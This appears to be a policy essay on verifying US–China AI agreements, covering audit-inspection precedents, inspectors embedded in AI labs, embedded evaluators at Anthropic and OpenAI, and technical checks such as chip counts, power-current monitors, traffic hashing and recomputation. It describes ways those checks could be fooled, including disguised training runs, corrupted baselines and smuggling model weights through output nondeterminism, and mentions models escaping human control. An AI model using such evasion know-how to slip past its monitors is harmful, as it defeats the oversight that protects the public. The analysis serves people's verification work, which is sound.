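The most useful precedent for inspecting AI companies in China may come from financial auditing rather than weapons inspections. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies on American stock exchanges. Its remit includes foreign accounting firms, and most countries agreed to terms for inspecting them. China held out for nearly 20 years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) says that China restricted access to audit documents in 2009 on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began trial inspections in 2016, but the Americans decided they were seeing too little, and the trial ended in an impasse.

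In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if a foreign government blocked inspection of its auditor for three years in a row. The law threatened about 200 Chinese companies worth some $1.3 trillion, with the first bans due in 2024. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that Chinese authorities were obstructing its inspections, a finding that counted towards the three years. On 26 August 2022 two Chinese regulators signed an agreement.

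The two governments described that agreement differently. The PCAOB said it alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, would see complete working papers (an auditor's record of the evidence it checked) with nothing blacked out, and could question anyone who had worked on an audit. According to CGTN's *Chinese authorities sign agreement with U.S. on audit oversight* (2022), the Chinese regulator emphasised that the two sides would coordinate inspection plans in advance, the Americans would get documents through Chinese authorities, and Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Both accounts can be accurate, since the PCAOB could choose what to see and still receive it through Chinese authorities. Outsiders cannot check, because neither government published the text, reportedly at China's request.

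China also described the arrangement as reciprocal, with each side entitled to inspect firms in the other country. The United States conceded almost nothing by this, since hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China. Like the Soviet inspectors at Magna, the clause seems to have served mainly to make the deal look equal.

The PCAOB tested the agreement immediately. Its *FACT SHEET* (2022) says that more than 30 of its staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and kept their choice secret until the agreement had been signed. They examined eight audits, some of which they added after the work had begun. They deliberately selected kinds that China had previously refused to open, including audits of large state-owned companies. On 15 December the PCAOB announced that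 it had had complete access for the first time. Its chair, Erica Williams, said this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created".

The PCAOB was judging its own success, and it had a reason not to report obstruction, because doing so would have hastened the expulsion of companies in which many Americans had invested. But the results suggest that the inspections were real, since the Chinese authorities would presumably have arranged better results if they had staged them. The Accountant reported the following May that inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits they reviewed and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers.

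Beijing still had several ways to protect its secrets. Inspectors would probably be limited to a "view only" review of restricted data, such as personal information, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. The law firm also expected Chinese companies to help decide what counted as a state secret before giving documents to their auditors, so some secrets would never reach the files that Americans could open. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they were leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may well have decided that some companies were too sensitive to expose and that the others could be inspected.

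The access has led to penalties for audit firms. In July 2025 the PCAOB permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and its only partner and fined them $75,000, partly over work for Luckin Coffee, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). Luckin's faked sales had helped push the delisting law through Congress.

American officials remain suspicious, however. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, the PCAOB's parent agency, told senators in February 2026 that new board members would examine how robust the access was. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, describes a worry that China may be "gaming" the agreement. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China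 in October, watching inspections in Shanghai and meeting senior regulators in Beijing. The Americans repeated that they would not lower their standards for China, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China had required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong in 2022, so their presence in Shanghai was a modest sign of progress.

The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects the audits of Alibaba and other listed companies, not the companies themselves. These inspections reveal a good deal about whether a company reports its finances honestly, but much less about how its business works. An AI agreement could use the same approach if both countries had competent outside auditors of AI companies and each could examine the files of the other's auditors.

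### Which conditions recur

| | What inspectors checked | Was it reciprocal? | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Size of loads leaving a factory | Yes | The rival would keep its missiles | Ran for the full 13 years |
| Chemical weapons | Listed chemicals | Yes | Lost trade | Still running |
| Biological protocol | Laboratories, with nothing definite to count | Yes | None | Never took effect |
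| End-use checks | Particular exported goods | No | Lost American technology | Still running, after long delays |
| Audit inspections | Accountants' files | Mostly on paper | Lost American stock listings | Still running, under suspicion |

Five cases cannot prove much, but reciprocity seems to matter less than one might expect. The biological protocol was fully reciprocal and failed, while the two programmes in China work although Americans do nearly all the inspecting. Reciprocity was probably essential between the superpowers because neither could have forced the other to admit inspectors. In the Chinese cases, a credible penalty took its place. China had objected to audit inspections on national security grounds for almost two decades, but it found a way to allow them within two years of the law that threatened its companies' listings.

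All the successful inspections used narrow access, but narrow access isn't enough on its own. The visits in the biological protocol were also narrow, since the host could decide what to show. Inspectors at Votkinsk could settle the question by measuring a missile's size, and inspectors can clear a chemical plant in much the same way by checking for the known structure of a nerve agent. But no equally small measurement can show whether a laboratory is planning to make a weapon.

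### How AI companies differ

An AI model is much closer to a drug company's microbe than to a missile, in that it is easily copied and its purpose is hard to see. Inspectors who watch a missile being destroyed know it is gone, but if they watch a company delete a model's weights, they cannot tell whether it has kept another copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that frontier models can reach terabytes, which may make copying them somewhat easier to detect than copying smaller files. But inspectors would be unlikely to notice a company copying its own model on its own machines.

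Inspectors can count AI chips, much as they counted missiles at Votkinsk, because only a few companies make the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear materials. Each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

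Inspectors could not count a data centre's output from the gate, as they could a missile factory's, because it leaves through a cable rather than on a lorry or a train. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. Even a correct count of the chips would not show what they were doing, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, and no chemical test can detect a forbidden training run. Shih and colleagues therefore ask how the aims of AI governance can be turned into concrete claims that someone could check, which negotiators on biological weapons never quite managed for laboratories.

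AI inspections would also have less time. The PCAOB finished its fieldwork in November 2022 and published its findings six months later, which is acceptable for accounts that describe the previous year, but a frontier AI company might train and release a new model in that time. The 120 days that BIS allows before it puts a company on the Entity List would also be far too long if a cheat needed only four months to win a decisive lead.

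*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear record. It concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than problems arms controllers have already managed. The preparation includes developing affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up an early, incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to. The audit case supports setting up such a system early. The trial inspections of 2016 failed, but according to Davis Polk the 2022 agreement built on the arrangements of the 2010s, and once the threat of delisting was serious, negotiators finished it within months.

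## Placing human inspectors inside AI companies

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety argued in AI Frontiers that a slowdown need not wait for new tools, because the United States and China could put inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They call this whole-lab inspection.

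Inspectors would work beside the staff in offices and data centres, where they could examine equipment and question people about their work. They could also search, but not change, the company's messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips were doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see, except that inspectors could not operate anything.

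An inspector might start with a list of the largest computing jobs, open the logs for one that looked odd, and then ask the engineer who launched it. AI agents would do much of the reading and pass anything suspicious to a person. Most of the records already exist, because companies save logs of their experiments to track compute. According to Choussat and Khoja, most companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data.

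### Rules that a chip count cannot check

Inspectors could check compliance with a cap on training compute with much less access than this. Whole-lab inspection is for rules about how compute is used, such as a limit on automated AI research. Inspectors could check whether the largest computing jobs were meant to make models more capable, how long agents worked without supervision, and how much compute the company spent running its own models internally. They could also confirm that no AI system was starting training runs or approving releases on its own.

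Another possible rule would limit post-training, which turns a model already trained on a huge body of text into a useful assistant or agent. Inspectors could look at the post-training tasks to see which abilities they targeted, and test the model before and after post-training.

A chip count would not help with either rule, because a data centre needs the same chips, and about as much electricity, whether its models are answering customers' questions or designing their successor. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes a kind of check that could prove a data centre was only running approved models, not training new ones. This could support a pause on training, but AI research agents would pass the check because they are approved models too.

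Sceptics of a slowdown say governments will accept only monitoring devices that protect company secrets, and that such devices cannot yet withstand tampering by a state. Choussat and Khoja largely accept this, but they would let the inspectors see the secrets. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, agrees that the technical tools aren't ready. He expects a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. If whole-lab inspection worked, the data centres could keep serving customers while engineers developed better tools.

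The claim that inspectors need no new technology seems right as far as collecting evidence goes. Interpreting the evidence is harder.

### Following one computing job

Suppose an agreement bans large post-training runs but, as Choussat and Khoja suggest, exempts safety research that does not make the model much more capable. A company then runs a job on 20,000 chips for ten days and declares that it is training a model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

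The inspector would ask for the training run's log, the exact code, the training tasks and the program that graded the model's answers, since the grading determines what the model learns. The inspector would also want to read the team's written plan and messages, interview two or three of the engineers separately, and use the company's own computers to test the model as it was before and after the run.

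Some of this evidence could quickly show whether the declaration is true. The declared job should have used 4.8 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for only 3 million and the chips were busy throughout, the chips were also running something else. If most of the tasks are ordinary programming exercises with no jailbreak, the declaration is false. The team's messages might also describe a target for coding ability that the plan leaves out.

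Now suppose that everything matches. In tests, successful jailbreaks have fallen from 12% to 4%, but the model's score on 500 programming tasks has risen from 60% to 63%. A rise that small could be chance, so the inspector repeats the test with several thousand tasks and finds that the rise is real. The company says it is a side effect, because a model that is better at recognising manipulative instructions is also better at following complicated ones. This explanation is plausible and hard to disprove. To decide whether a three-point rise breaks the agreement, the inspector needs a threshold that the negotiators set in advance, for a test that both sides accepted.

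The inspector would have an even harder time if the job consisted of thousands of AI agents doing safety research. Agents that can design and run safety experiments can probably do other AI research too. The inspector could confirm that every experiment was about safety and still not know whether the company had come closer to automating the rest of its work.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" with more confidence than the science supports. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An exception for safety research would therefore have to define it narrowly, perhaps as a list of permitted kinds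 of training, which would exclude some useful work.

### Evaluators already inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest existing practice is voluntary, and both organizations involved are American. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides what falls into those categories.

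On 5 November, METR published its first major result from inside Anthropic, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An inspector enforcing a limit on automated research would need to know something similar. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR's researchers held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data on compute, staffing and AI use, and took no payment. They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. They guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration.

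Access clearly gave METR's evaluators better information than Anthropic had given the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confidently worded private version, which METR was allowed to read. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

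If a treaty had banned AI from doubling the speed of research, all this access would not have shown whether Anthropic was breaking it, even though the company was cooperating.

The public also has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

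OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced its first agreements, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms of two of these agreements with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
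|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, with selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Redactions | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
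| Publication | No company veto | Claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may ask for more access, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how its work was limited.

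Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack, where employees talk to one another (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

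Even METR's better access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant that close to a client would have to step aside.

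### When the inspector works for a rival state

A Chinese inspector would have few friends at Anthropic, and a treaty could prevent the company from removing the inspector, which would answer two of Gyges's objections. But redacting the inspector's report would no longer protect the company. METR's staff can see Anthropic's secrets because Anthropic can redact those secrets from what everyone else reads. A Chinese inspector would be one of the people Anthropic most wants to keep its secrets from. The company would therefore have to withhold documents from the inspector, and any of those documents might contain evidence of a violation.

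Anthropic has been reluctant to show its evidence even to a friendly country's parliament. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of a House of Commons committee writes that the company declined his request for the unredacted report. He asked again on 4 December, this time for a confidential copy. A company this cautious would probably admit Chinese officials only if American law required it to. The US government would also have to exempt them from its export controls, since its June order barred foreign nationals from even using one of Anthropic's models.

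Inspectors would also learn less from interviews. An engineer may speak freely to a METR evaluator but would be more guarded with an official from the rival government, especially with a company lawyer in the room. A Chinese engineer who told an American inspector about a secret project might be prosecuted for espionage. The agreement could include protections for such people, but the United States would struggle to find out whether China was honoring them.

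### Do the secrets leak anyway?

Choussat and Khoja reply that companies would lose little by admitting a rival country's inspectors, because their secrets already leak. Employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on Slack. A government can also bribe or coerce insiders, hack a company's networks or plant spyware in its hardware. They think that if one country raced ahead, its discoveries would soon reach its rival anyway.

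*The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how Hacktron, a security start-up, broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A state's hackers could surely do the same. In 2024, American prosecutors also charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms.

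But while these cases show that theft is possible, they don't show that China already has most of what American companies know. The best-documented Chinese copying is distillation, which captures how a model behaves without revealing how its developer trained it. If Chinese companies had been able to steal the weights or the full training method, they would have had much less reason to send American models millions of questions. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it thinks it still has secrets to protect, although it may be more worried about OpenAI than about China.

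Occasional theft is also worth less than continuous authorised access. A thief gets only the files that one account can open, cannot ask what they mean, and may lose access once someone notices. An inspector could search the whole company, ask engineers why an experiment worked after earlier versions failed, and return to see what the team tried next. The victim of a theft can also retaliate, but a company would have little basis for objecting when an inspector read what the agreement allowed.

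Suppose, hypothetically, that spies can already obtain 40% of a company's valuable discoveries and inspectors would see 90%. Admitting the inspectors would expose an extra 50 percentage points. If better security cut the spies' share to 10%, inspection would expose an extra 80 points. Existing leaks therefore reduce the added exposure from inspection without eliminating it, and better security increases it. Choussat and Khoja expect that even companies that fixed their obvious security flaws would find it enormously difficult to keep a state out. They are probably right for the next year or two. But companies have other good reasons to improve their security, including stopping criminals and containing runaway models, and no government would ask them to stay vulnerable just to reduce the added exposure from a treaty.

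A better argument for admitting inspectors is that a slowdown makes the companies' secrets less useful. A Chinese company that learned a better training method from an inspector could not use it in a large run without breaking the agreement, and American inspectors would be there to notice. But if the agreement collapsed, both countries would restart the race knowing most of each other's methods. The United States would have lost much of its lead, and each side is most tempted to cut safety when the race is close. The risk of whole-lab inspection therefore depends heavily on how long both governments expect the agreement to last.

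### Too much to read, and whom to believe

METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question about one company. Keeping a team of that size on each of four questions at ten companies would take 100 full-time inspectors. The two governments could easily pay them but would have trouble finding them, because most people who understand frontier training well enough already work for AI companies.

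AI agents could reduce how much inspectors have to read, but some would remain. If a company produces a million messages and log entries a day and the agents flag one in a thousand, inspectors still have a thousand to check each day. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors might use the company's own agents, but a rival government would be unlikely to trust a company's model to report on the company. The company would not want a foreign model reading all its messages. Both might accept an open model that experts from each country had examined, running on a computer that never left the building.

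Nearly everything the inspectors read would come from the company's own records, which may be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes, for example, that a company's monitors may not cover every place it uses a model. Interviews and independent measurements of the chips could reveal some gaps, but not a project at an undeclared site.

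Either side could also recruit spies through the inspections. An intelligence agency might send its own officers as inspectors or use the visits to befriend engineers, and the host might bribe an inspector to overlook something. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, and its rules for assessors include cooling-off periods. A treaty could let each government reject individual inspectors, as the chemical weapons treaty does. But a cooling-off period could not stop an inspector from going home and advising the Chinese or US government on what to fund next.

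Inspectors would be targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but it regards both incidents as near misses. An inspectorate with notes on every frontier company in two countries would attract much more capable attackers, including from countries outside the agreement. It could instead leave its notes in a safe at each company, if it could be sure the company would not read them.

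## Checking chips and data centres without seeing company secrets

Inspectors' notes would attract fewer hackers if they contained little worth stealing. Engineers are therefore working on checks that let a company prove one agreed statement, such as "no training run at this site used more than 10²⁶ operations", without revealing anything else. As Lawfare explains, the company runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other side only the result, with evidence that it used the right program and data.

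The statement has to be narrow enough to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples: that certain chips are used only for inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and not for training, that the model they run has passed certain tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. The approach also has support in China, where Dong of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

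A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals very little. If inspectors could keep asking whether a training run was above or below a size they chose, ten answers would narrow the size down to about a thousandth of the original range. The agreement would have to set the questions in advance, or the inspectors would end up measuring the rival's progress.

### Three approaches and six layers

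In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to police AI training through its chips. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Companies would keep enough records of their training runs to reproduce those fingerprints, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips. Most later schemes use some version of this method.

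In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih and colleagues distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treat the three as complementary. Inspectors and auditors fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs and repeated calculations under proof, and monitoring equipment in chips, cables and power supplies under infrastructure.

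Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work more finely, into six layers. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, network taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues think the layers that use people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that anyone cheating could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

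The table lists the main technical methods, roughly in the order in which inspectors would use them.

| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it reveals | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips | Chips missing from a declared site | Number, type and location of chips | Usable now |
| Slowing the links between groups of chips | Prevents most large training runs | Almost nothing | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
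| Measuring power or current | Training declared as something else | When chips are busy, and roughly with what | Laboratory test |
| Fingerprinting network traffic | Records that the company alters later | Volume and timing of traffic | Designs and pilots |
| Recomputing samples | Work that differs from its description | Pass or fail, if the facility is secure | Pilot on one rack |
| Cryptographic proof | Answers from an unapproved model | Nothing beyond the claim | Works, but very costly |
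| Logs kept by the chip | Many kinds of undeclared work | Depends on the log | Serious security problems unsolved |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would use on-site inspectors, the oldest method, but only three would have anyone rerun a company's declared work.

### Declaring, counting and sealing the chips

Each country would first declare its AI data centres and the chips in them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. None of this needs new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable today, but notes that it cannot monitor a site continuously. Cameras and seals have to cover the time between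 visits. Avellar and Grunewald also list inspection by video link, which they consider relatively established and intrusive only during setup.

A count of chips soon goes out of date unless inspectors also track new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would have few places to watch because the supply chain is so concentrated, but those places would include Chinese factories, since Huawei and others now design AI chips in China.

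The negotiators would also have to decide which data centres are too small to matter. Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. But Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, because methods for splitting a training run across sites are improving. Covering smaller sites would mean inspecting more of them and requiring more ordinary businesses to admit inspectors.

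Once the chips are in place, limiting the connections between them could make large training runs very inefficient while still allowing inference. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training a large model requires the chips to exchange huge amounts of data constantly, whereas an answer to a customer is a short piece of text that slow connections can carry. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and switches but no code, so the company would expose almost nothing.

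Limiting link speeds suits a pause on training better than a cap, because a company allowed to train up to a cap still needs fast links. The limit also becomes less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Inspectors could adjust the permitted speed, but only if the agreement let them do so without a new treaty.

### Recording what the chips compute

Fast links alone don't show what work a data centre is doing, so inspectors need some record of it. Sensors are the least intrusive source. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported a test with a coil that measures the electric current flowing to an AI chip. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or doing inference, then built a monitor using only examples of idling and inference. The monitor raised an alarm when the current stopped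 looking like this permitted work.

In tests, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test that alternated training with declared inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that false-alarm rate, if each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor, inspectors would get about 270,000 false alarms a day. They could probably ignore most of them, since a forbidden training run large enough to matter would set off thousands of monitors together. But a harmless software update might do the same, so inspectors would need a way to tell the two apart.

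The monitor also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm almost the whole time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. But a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training while appearing to work perfectly. So inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely, and probably make a new one whenever the company changed its equipment or software.

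Network traffic contains far more detail and far more secrets than electric current. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep a record of this traffic without revealing its contents. A device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that passed. Changing even one character of the data would change the hash completely, but nobody could work out the data from the hash.

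The company would keep the data and the other government would keep the hashes. Months later, an inspector could pick a hash and demand the data behind it. If the company had since altered that data, its hash would no longer match the one the government held. The inspector could therefore decide what to check after the company had committed to its records.

This aims to stop a company from getting undeclared results out of the building, but would not directly stop it from training a forbidden model inside. The biggest remaining gap is that a model's answers can carry hidden information, because repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a company with 200,000 chips running at full capacity could smuggle out a terabyte, about the size of a large model, in under three days. The remedy is to make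 the calculations exactly repeatable. DeepSeek has already published software that does this for one of its frontier models, with little apparent loss of speed.

Chips could also keep the record themselves. Some Nvidia chips already have a mode called confidential computing, which protects a calculation from the machine's owner and can show which code is running. Two governments could use it to run an agreed test on a model that only one of them may see. Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure against a well-funded state, and a state that owns the data centre can work on the chips unobserved for as long as it wants.

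### Balancing the compute account

With the chips counted, inspectors can compare the work they could have done with the work the company says they did. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed on average. There are 2.592 million seconds in 30 days, and in that time the site performs

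100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

The company's declared work adds up to 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves 2.4 × 10²⁵, about 23% of the total, unaccounted for. That is as much as the whole site could do in a week.

If the agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations and the assumed 40% rate of use is right, the inspectors can conclude that no hidden run at this site broke the cap this month. The result is very sensitive to that rate. The inspectors cannot conclude that a hidden run took place, because the missing operations may never have happened. Some chips may have been broken, waiting to be installed or held as spares.

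| Actual average use | Operations performed | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 × 10²⁵ | About 0% |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | 23% |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁶ | 38% |

A declaration that matches the inspectors' estimate isn't conclusive either. If the company declared 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations and the inspectors assumed average chip use of 40%, the figures would match. But if its engineers had raised average use to 50%, the company could have hidden 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Power sensors would help to show how heavily the chips had been used, although Baker and colleagues list predicting a given job's power use among the problems researchers still have to solve. The two sides would also have to agree on a number format, since many chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers.

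Small gaps also add up. A site with 2.4 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations every month could exceed the cap in just over four months, and five such sites working together could exceed it within one month. Inspectors would therefore have to total the gaps over time and across all of a company's sites. The company could avoid much of this problem by switching off chips it didn't need and letting inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

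A more detailed record of how companies use their compute could support limits on AI research as well as training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log who ran each job, on which chips, when, and with what model and data. Every two weeks or so, a company would publish how it had divided its compute between customers, safety work and research that makes models more capable, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's hypothetical example, research that makes models more capable uses about two-thirds of the compute without a slowdown and 20% with one.

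Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not hold up if a slowdown put companies under pressure to cheat. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for research, the most it was allowed, might really be using 26%, nearly a third over the limit. An agreement could allow for that by setting the limit a little lower.

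Deciding what counts as research on capabilities is harder. Dean and Larsen concede that they cannot define it precisely, and their account would involve the same borderline cases that an inspector reading company records would face. The account also reveals how much of its compute each company uses for research, which rivals would like to know. Two governments could instead have the auditor report only whether the share was below the limit.

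Even so, some account of this kind seems hard to avoid. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs one, except plans that shut the chips off altogether. Even a rule that doesn't mention compute, such as a delay on using a new model inside the company, needs one, because the company could break the rule by running the model on chips that nobody was monitoring.

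### Repeating a sample of the work

The account shows how much work a company has declared. To check whether the company's description of that work is true, inspectors can rerun randomly chosen pieces of it and compare the results.

They need surprisingly few pieces, however large the data centre is. If a fraction f of the declared work is false, k random samples have a 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ chance of including at least one false piece. In the example above, suppose the company trained a forbidden model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and declared them as customer traffic. A quarter of its 8 × 10²⁵ declared operations would be false, and ten samples would have a 94% chance of including a false piece. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 samples would give a 96% chance of catching a company that had misreported 0.1% of its work.

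Repeating the work would also take fairly little computing power. If the company divided a month's work into a million equal pieces and inspectors repeated 300 of them, they would have a 95% chance of catching misreporting that affected 1% of the work. Those 300 pieces would be 0.03% of the declared work, and 1,000 chips could repeat them in about 17 hours.

Those 1,000 chips would have to be somewhere both sides trusted. Repeating a piece of training requires the model's weights, the code and the data, which are the secrets the arrangement is meant to protect. The company must be sure that only a "pass" or "fail" leaves the building, and the other government must be sure that the computer isn't rigged to produce a "pass". Scher and Thiergart say such a facility would be difficult to achieve, and Baker and colleagues list it among the things nobody has yet built.

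Some of the technology for these checks exists. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Two runs of the same calculation normally differ slightly, so the pilot uses a method designed to distinguish these small differences from the larger ones that suggest a different model was used.

Recomputation shows that the company did the work it declared, but not that it declared all of its work. The sample is drawn only from declared work, so inspectors still need the compute account to confirm that little is missing. A match does not show whether a job declared as safety research also made the model more capable.

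### Proving which model ran

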